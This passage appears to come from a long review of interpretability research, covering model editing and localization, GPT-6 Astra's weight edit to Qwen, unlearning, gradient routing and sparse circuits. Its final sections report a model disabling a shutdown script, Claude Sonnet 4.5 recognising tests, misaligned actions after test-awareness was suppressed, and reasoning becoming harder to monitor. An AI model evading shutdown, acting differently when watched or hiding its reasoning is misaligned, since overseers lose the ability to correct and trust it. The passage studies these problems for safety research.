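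A likely explanation is that one layer's addition to the residual stream can outweigh what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which is a difficulty for this idea because it means later layers must depend on receiving information at the right stage.

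Tracing did help in choosing the token position and the type of block to edit, though not the layer. It drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others.

Studies can also disagree because some compare averages and others compare individual facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, for example, correlated tracing scores with editing success across layers. Such a correlation can be high merely because tracing and editing both work best in the middle layers, so it doesn't show that a fact with a trace in layer 18 is easier to edit there.

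Hase and colleagues tested short English statements on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using methods that work on whole layers. A method that locates individual neurons or directions might be a better guide to editing. But their result is enough to reject the assumption that an edit must work best where the fact is stored.

### Locating what fine-tuning added

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) went beyond the narrow test of a single fact and searched for everything a model gained from fine-tuning on a subject. Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on 1,024 examples from one of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) or PubMedQA (biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe).

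Asiaee then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same prompt and copied the activations of a few components from the fine-tuned model into the original. The measure was

recovery = (patched model's score − original model's score) / (fine-tuned model's score − original model's score)

where the score is the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, including the special token that ends it. There were 408 components to choose from, comprising 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee ranked them by patching and then tested the highest-ranked ones together.

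| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Recovered by 5 components | Recovered by 16 components | Share of the gain from the ending token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 3.82 | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

On two benchmarks, about 1% of the components accounted for more than 90% of the gain. (A recovery above 100% means that the patched model scored slightly better than the fine-tuned one.) The result was similar in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where patching five MLP blocks recovered 94% of the gain on PubMedQA.

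But the last column changes how to interpret this result, because most of the gain on MMLU came from learning to stop after the answer's letter. The fine-tuned model chose the right letter only 23.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. On PubMedQA, it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions, and its accuracy of 54.1% was about what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The five components therefore carried a habit of answering in a certain form much more than knowledge of medicine. On GSM8K, where the reference answers are worked solutions averaging 98 tokens, the gain was spread much more widely across components.

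If a few components carry a gain, it might seem enough to train only those components. Asiaee proves a bound that separates two ways this can fail. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, and the bound concerns the best result an adapter near the chosen components could achieve:

adapter's loss ≤ fine-tuned model's loss + L × (patching gap + approximation gap)

L is an upper bound on how quickly the loss changes as the outputs change. The patching gap is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the fully fine-tuned model. It is large if the search chose the wrong components or too few. The approximation gap is the distance between the patched model's outputs and the closest outputs the adapter can produce.

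The second gap exists because patching supplies activations directly, while an adapter has to compute them. Suppose a head in layer 10 of the fine-tuned model writes a useful vector, but only because layer 6 has learned to supply the information it needs. Copying the head's activation into the original model works, but training the head alone may not, because its input still lacks that information. With L = 1, a patching gap of 0.05 and an approximation gap of 0.60, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.65, and a better search for components could remove at most 0.05 of it. Asiaee did not measure either gap in the experiments, so the bound explains how training can fail on components where patching works, but not how much each gap contributes.

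Asiaee tested adapters directly by training them on selected layers of Pythia-410M and comparing five ways of distributing the same number of trainable weights. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) over nine settings, with adapters of about 393,000 to 4.7 million weights.

| Where the adapter's weights went | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers with the highest patching scores | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
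| Random layers | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Layers that fine-tuning had changed most | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Layers whose activity differed most between subjects | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |
| All 24 layers | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On GSM8K, choosing layers by patching gave the worst result of the five, and spreading the weights over the whole model gave the best. On the other two benchmarks, patching had the lowest average loss, but its lead over random layers was smaller than the variation between training runs.

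This is a weaker test of localization than it seems. Asiaee chose the layers by the scores of their attention heads, although MLP blocks made up at least three of the top five components on every benchmark, so the adapters may have missed some of the blocks that had recovered the gain. Training the top-ranked MLP blocks would be a fairer comparison.

### What GPT-6 Astra's edit repaired

In November 2026, an edit to a small Qwen model attracted wide attention because it seemed to combine a correct diagnosis with a precise repair. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on an instruction-following test roughly tripled.

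Astra used Python programs to do this work on Qwen rather than simply reading the weights, as Honnibal (2026) stresses in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*. Astra could also run the model 50 times on batches of problems or texts. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports a total of 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours.

The fault was in Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often repeated the same few lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened on 93% of the MATH-500 answers. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra dealt with this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, subtracted one average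 from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u in which the stream shifts when the model loops.

Astra then edited MLP neurons in layers 15 and 19. Each neuron's output vector w has a component along u, and the edit subtracts a multiple α of that component:

new w = w − α (u · w) u

At α = 1 the component disappears. At α = 6, a neuron that used to add 1 unit along u adds −5 units, so it now pushes the model away from looping. Astra tried several versions on practice problems.

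| Edit in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| All neurons, random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last version became the final edit, which covers 131,072 weights (2 × 64 output vectors with 1,024 coordinates each). The random direction had almost no effect, so the choice of u mattered. But reversing the component worked better than removing it, probably because other layers also write along u and the edited neurons had to cancel more than their own contribution. If so, the edit partly overrides what other layers write, like a ROME edit in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

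The two edits also have the same mathematical form. Adding a rank-one matrix uvᵀ to the weights changes a block's output for neuron activations h as follows:

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

Both edits add a fixed vector, scaled according to the neurons' activations. In ROME, v responds mainly to one subject's key, while in Astra's edit it combines the activity of 64 neurons. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies Astra's edit as activation steering, the established technique of pushing activations along a chosen direction. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which steering can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, and notes that researchers still choose where to steer by rules of thumb.

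An independent re-run gives fairly clear evidence that little of the sixfold rise reflects better maths. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), a GitHub user first repeated the original conditions and got nearly the same baseline, 7.2%. The user then ran the unedited model with thinking mode off, its default setting. With the same token limit, it scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers were cut off by the limit.

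Other tests gave similar results. In a separate replication, Jonathan Coletti measured 45.8% for the unedited model with thinking off and 50.2% for the edited model with thinking on. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured 41.0% for the unedited model with thinking off, using different sampling settings. The score depends on the token limit, since the GitHub user got 30.0% with a limit of 8,000.

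The edit therefore repaired the model's ability to finish its answers. Goedecke (2026) likewise argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that Qwen was not bad at maths before the edit. Takehi and colleagues agree that stopping the loops let the model finish answers it could already work out. They also tried Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. They defend their comparison by pointing out, correctly, that switching thinking off doesn't fix the weights, but the sixfold rise mostly reflects how far the loops had lowered Qwen's original score.

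In Coletti's tests with thinking off, where there was little looping to fix, the repair also lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 2.2 points (95% interval 0.1 to 4.3).

The evidence on reliability is limited. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) notes that Astra made only one attempt with each allowance of model runs. With 25 runs instead of 50, its edit brought the MATH-500 score only to 14.1%, and nobody knows how different the result of a second attempt would be.

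### A different place to fix the same fault

If Astra's edit worked because looping arises in layers 15 and 19, edits in distant layers should do little to stop it, but Syed found some that were effective. Syed trained a small set of Qwen's weights, those with the largest gradients, on the model's own correct answers to practice problems. With thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 1,398 weights this way raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 42.9%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights raised it only to 16.3%.

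About 64% of the chosen weights belonged to four channels in the first three layers. A channel here is one number computed by an attention block, with its own output vector, much like a neuron in an MLP block. These four channels stood out because their activations hardly changed from token to token. One channel in layer 2 had an average activation of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067. Adding 0.1 to one of its output weights therefore adds about −0.27 to one coordinate of the residual stream at every token of any text.

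Many neural networks have bias terms, which are trainable constants added to a layer's output, but Qwen's linear layers have none. Syed argues that training favoured the same push everywhere, towards finishing sooner, and that without bias terms the nearly constant channels were the easiest way to supply it. To check this, Syed trained only the four channels, then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors, one for each layer. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the fixed vectors, 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% with neither.

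The gradients pointed to the first three layers because a constant was easy to write there, which is no evidence that looping starts in those layers. There is better evidence that the neurons Astra edited are related to looping. Before the edit, they wrote 40–56% more along u in answers that looped than in answers that finished. But Syed's edit stopped the loops while leaving the stream's alignment with u almost unchanged, so it didn't act through Astra's direction.

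Syed also compared the edits under the original conditions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra's | 131,072 | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's small edit | 1,398 | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Syed's large edit, half strength | 139,750 | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's and Syed's large edit, half strength | 270,764 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

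Which edit is better depends on how long the model may think. At the full limit, Astra's edit scores higher than Syed's small edit, and combining the two scores higher still. At 4,096 tokens, however, Astra's edit scores only 6.7%, against 39.5% for Syed's. Syed tentatively suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning, while a weakened constant push makes the model stop once it is done.

The small size of an edit is also poor evidence of localization. When Syed trained 139,750 weights in random positions, about as many as Astra changed, the model scored 43.4% at the shorter limit. Weights chosen by gradient did no better at that size. In this case, a random sample of about 0.016% of the model's weights was enough, as long as training set their values.

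More than one edit also worked within Astra's two layers. Barry used a standard optimization method to choose which neurons to edit and by how much, and matched Astra's score with about 16,300 changed weights (51.7% against 50.9%). Other methods don't require finding a region. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction in the space of all the weights, which the experimenter adds to the model or removes from it.

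This freedom helps someone who only wants to change a behaviour. The best place to edit is wherever a small change has the desired effect and few others, which an experimenter can find by trying edits and measuring the results. Tracing can still suggest where to start. But a successful edit adds little evidence that the behaviour arises at the edited location, unless the experimenter shows that equally strong edits elsewhere fail.

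### Removing knowledge or suppressing answers

Overriding is enough to rewrite a fact but not to remove one. Unlearning is training or editing meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous information. It can suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives "Spain" a logit of 6 and "Sweden" a logit of 1. The probability of "Spain" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. An edit that adds 10 to the logit of "Sweden" lowers this to 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. The edit changes neither the logit of "Spain" nor the computation that produced it, so the low probability does not show that the edit erased the fact.

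Fact erasure in the experiments by Hase and colleagues aims only to make the right answer less likely, so it may not remove the underlying knowledge. If tracing places a fact in layers 16–20 and an edit in layer 6 stops the model from stating it, the later layers may still hold what they held before. Removing the knowledge requires changing whatever stores it, including any backup copies, so the original location matters again.

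Qwen's loops show that a score can greatly understate a model's ability. With the same weights, the unedited model scored about 8% in one mode and 44–52% in the other. An evaluator who saw only the first score could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. Evaluators of unlearning can make the same mistake if they ask only the questions used in training.

A test of removal should therefore also cover other phrasings, other languages and tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it. Researchers can also check whether a probe can still recover the fact from the model's activations, and compare all these results with those of a model that never learned the fact. If the edited model does better than the other on any of these tests, some of the knowledge remains. If it does no better, removal is more plausible, but the tests may have missed a way the model can use the fact.

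## Can training confine a function to a known region?

The methods described so far search a trained model for the region responsible for a behaviour. The alternative is to choose the region before training and let certain text change only the weights inside it, so that the experimenter knows in advance which components to remove.

### Gradient routing

Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, and normally any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on the example. The forward pass stays the same, so all components still contribute to the prediction, but the blocked ones don't learn from that example.

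A toy network with two blocks shows the effect. Its residual stream is a single number, and each block has a general neuron and a neuron designated for virology. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its weight, and the block adds the results to the stream. The general neurons start with a weight of 1 and the designated ones with 0, so an input of 1 becomes 2 after the first block and 4 after the second. If the correct output is 5, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.05, one training step changes the weights as follows.

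| Training step | General neuron, block 1 | Designated neuron, block 1 | General neuron, block 2 | Designated neuron, block 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, any text | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Gradient routing, virology text | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Gradient routing, other text | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

After an ordinary step on a virology text, the output is 4.84. Setting the designated weights back to 0 lowers it only to 4.41, because the step also changed the general neurons' weights. After a routed step, the output is 4.31, and removing the designated neurons returns it to exactly 4.

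The designated neuron in block 1 changes by only 0.05 because it affects the output along two paths, directly through the stream and through the general neuron in block 2. Routing blocks the gradient on the second path.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch with routing, and then delete the extra neurons. A little fine-tuning on other text repairs the damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They mainly compared it with data filtering, which means training a new model without those stories. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model resisted relearning best. When some of the labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, but somewhat worsened performance on the other stories.

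Cloud and colleagues explain this by what they call absorption. Once the designated neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error for the general neurons to learn from. Absorption can extend to related words. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, and the same coordinate came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

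Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the removal wasn't selective at first. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and tried to restore the lost knowledge with two of the hazardous texts. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous texts and 0.03 higher on web text. The effect was selective but small, since a rise of 0.18 makes the right token only about 17% less likely on average.

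Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent that could walk to either of two kinds of square, and routed what it learned about each kind to a different module. They could then steer the agent to the desired kind of square by using only the module for that kind, even though they had labelled few of the training episodes.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It computes all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the general weights to zero. In the toy network, both designated weights would change by 0.10. In a real MLP block, the method also freezes the general neurons' output vectors, which could change under the earlier version.

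The second difference is that the designated weights are set to zero when the model processes text that is clearly about something else, so the model learns to process that text without them.

| Text | Designated weights | General weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the target subject | Learn | Frozen |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They compared the result with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much of an ordinary model's training compute would have been enough to reach the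 same loss.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than strict filtering, but it had the worst result on general topics. The filtered models exceeded 100% there because they used the compute saved by skipping biology to train on other articles. Compared with the weak filter, masking therefore wasted about 14% of the compute for general topics, not just 5%.

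The model's biology score was also low before the ablation, equivalent to only 15% of ordinary training, so masking had mostly prevented the model from learning biology rather than storing it in the designated region. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change some shared weights and enlarged the region, the score was 70% before the ablation and 12% after it, which is better evidence that the region held the ability.

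A test of tolerance to missing labels used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights, and leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easy case because so many of its words never occur in English.

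The Wikipedia model relearned biology slowly. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture that was half biology, it took 350 steps to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, the same number as the strictly filtered model. Those steps contained 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds as many as the original training data contained. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, took only 50 steps.

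The masked model might have relearned slowly just because it was worse in general. To check, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on general topics. The masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been easy to recover.

### Results at larger scale

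*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds small modules to every MLP block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else. Offering the same choice by filtering the training data would require a separate model for each combination of subjects.

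At every size, removing a module had much the same effect as filtering. The gap between these models and an ordinary one on removed subjects grew with size, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The evidence is thinner at 2 and 5 billion parameters, with only one run each. The 5-billion run also combined gradients differently, which probably inflated its performance on virology with the virology module on.

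Adapters can also produce this separation. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. This did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were available. GRAM did better when they removed half the labels in a model with 400 million parameters. With the modules removed, its performance on the four subjects was equivalent to 60% of ordinary training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters. But they removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably keep missing the same kinds of text, which could leave too few labelled examples of those kinds for absorption to work well.

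GRAM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, though the test used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to train a model built with GRAM to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

### Knowledge that two functions share

Some knowledge is useful both for the topic a developer wants to confine to one region and for other topics. For example, knowing how cells make proteins helps a model predict articles about viruses and digestion. If the general weights learn this from the digestion articles, the model keeps that knowledge when the developer removes the virology region. If only the virology region learns it, removing the region makes the model worse at predicting the digestion articles.

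Even simple tasks overlap in this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of the digits 0 to 4. Its compressed codes also allowed accurate reconstructions of the digits 5 to 9, which were not in its training data.

GRAM has a setting for how much sharing to allow, meaning how often text on a special subject also updates the general weights. Roland and colleagues varied this setting in a small model trained on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters as the special subjects. They measured performance as the percentage of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so the results aren't comparable with the percentages for Wikipedia.

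| How often special topics update the general weights | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 90% | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| 30% of the time | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Always | 97% | 104% | 89% | 97% |

More sharing improved everything, including performance on the topics meant to be removed. Even with no sharing, the model did fairly well on those topics because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. Filtering has the same limitation, with a score of 78% on removed topics.

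The model's general ability can also come to depend on the designated regions. When one of the modules was always switched on during training on general stories, removing all the modules lowered performance on those stories to 79%. When the modules were always off during that training, the model scored 98% without them but only 87% with one switched on. Settings between these extremes avoided both problems.

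*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finer division, in which each source of text gets its own random selection from a pool of neurons. The selections are independent even for closely related sources, which reduces accidental sharing between them. No such arrangement can remove knowledge that the model also learns from the remaining text. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another that depends on the same knowledge, and claim only that routing could lessen this trade-off.

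### Sparse weights without assigned functions

Researchers can also train a model so that its regions are easier to isolate, without deciding in advance what each region does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one function over many neurons.

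The experimenters still had to search for the circuits. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that could still perform well with everything else set to its average value. When a sparse model and an ordinary dense model had the same loss on Python code, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

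The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double quotation marks and a negative one for single. The first neuron's output determines where an attention head in a later layer attends, and the head copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

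Gao and colleagues used their understanding of another circuit to predict new failures. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average. The full model did close long nested lists wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits are also less complete than they appear in the ablation tests. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse when everything outside them took values from random text instead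 of averages.

### Ordinary models may not separate as easily

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well, and found that the circuits for the same tasks were far larger in the dense model. How easily a function can be isolated therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly reports that many single weights can be explained individually in sparse models but not in dense ones.

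Gradient routing gives even less reason to expect separate regions in ordinary models. The designated neurons hold virology because training stopped other neurons from learning it, whereas in ordinary training every text can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers pruned the neurons for a concept from a finished model, and the model quickly relearned it. The fast relearning after RMU is weaker evidence, because RMU doesn't try to find and delete a region and so could leave a removable one in place.

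In a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between them. They found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used small four-layer models. A translated change is also a patch along a direction, so it could work through a pathway that the dense model doesn't normally use.

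## When is a local test enough, and what needs a fuller account?

Most models in use were not trained to keep their functions in separate regions, so researchers have to decide how much of such a model they need to understand. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that partial understanding is often enough to make AI safer, and that more researchers should work on concrete problems.

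The team bases part of its case on disappointments. Other parts of a network can compensate for an intervention, which makes the results hard to interpret, and modern models spread their work over long written reasoning and many tool calls. The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a model's activations. That score improved, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more by trying the features on real tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for.

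The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in an existing model, and tries the simplest methods first.

For example, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The model always complied when they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and they did not go on to examine its activations.

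### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main example that Nanda and colleagues give did require access to a model's internals. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned actions, such as deceiving its operators or destroying evidence. In one invented scenario, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is due, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of 100 such prompts. But more than 80% of the time it said that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising one.

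Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers checked this. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token, and ran the tests again.

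All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also produced misaligned actions, on at most 8–9% of prompts, though most produced them on 5% or fewer. As a control, the researchers pushed against ten random features as strongly as against the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

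The control doesn't cover everything. The random features don't exactly match the four directions that came from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not standardize the lengths of those four. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best direction was one of them. The researchers also adjusted the strengths by hand to get the largest effects they could without garbling the model's text. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and even without allowing for that selection, 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%.

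The effect was smaller or absent on two other sets of tests.

| Tests | Unaltered model mentioned a test | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, directions suppressed | Misaligned, older Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

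Suppressing a direction that represents being tested might also make the model behave worse because that direction is mixed with one that represents ethical behaviour. This could happen even if the model's behaviour did not depend on whether it was being tested. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considered it less likely because neither the prompts nor the chosen features referred to good or bad conduct. The financial crimes tests offer a little more evidence against it. The model rarely mentioned being tested there, and suppressing the directions did not make it misbehave, although one might expect it to if the directions directly supported ethical behaviour.

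The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody intervenes. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved, and used the activity of four features to predict which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were weak but better than chance. The features therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaves well in one case and badly in another.

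The experiment supports the conclusion that the model scored 0% partly because it recognised tests. Anthropic could draw that conclusion without knowing the mechanism, and it was reason enough not to take the score at face value. Nanda and colleagues go further, writing that the experiment revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That figure describes an altered model on one set of artificial scenarios, and nobody knows how close it is to the rate for the unaltered model in situations it believes are real.

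The result also does not show that the model was hiding bad intentions. Anthropic notes that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that the altered model was at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models.

### Objections to working towards a target

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that researchers who pursue a measurable target tend to neglect understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more work than using only its inputs and outputs. If researchers compare the results of the two approaches, only the internals projects that beat the easier methods will survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

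Nanda and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warn that a lie detector could score very well by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They recommend looking continually for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, and changing the task when one is found. They also argue that a task can measure understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Predicting the effect of an untried intervention is another such test.

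Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their main example doesn't quite follow their own advice. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Steering along several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. A team that measured success only by those mentions could have stopped there and concluded that test recognition made no difference. Jack Lindsey, whose team did this work, told Nanda and colleagues that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

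A reader's comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues argues more broadly for open-ended study. It says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years would have served them badly. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true of interpretability, and report that their own team disagrees about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They want some of it to continue, but believe researchers already do more than its value justifies because they enjoy it. They recommend limiting it to perhaps two weeks before looking for a concrete prediction to test. Neither side has data on which approach produces more, so they mostly disagree about how to divide researchers' time.

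The Gemini case raises the objection that if reading the model's reasoning and rewording a prompt were enough, it isn't obvious why anyone should study activations. Nanda and colleagues reply that internals are useful where other methods are hard to apply. For instance, Anthropic could in principle have written more realistic tests, but models can recognise text that other models wrote, which rules out most easy ways of producing such tests. In other cases, Nanda and colleagues are content to use whatever works.

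But simple methods may become less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that settled the Gemini case could therefore miss more in newer models.

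Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering, but for partly different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were impressed by how much they could learn without looking inside a model, while Anthropic's expect learning this way to become harder.

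### How far fuller accounts have got

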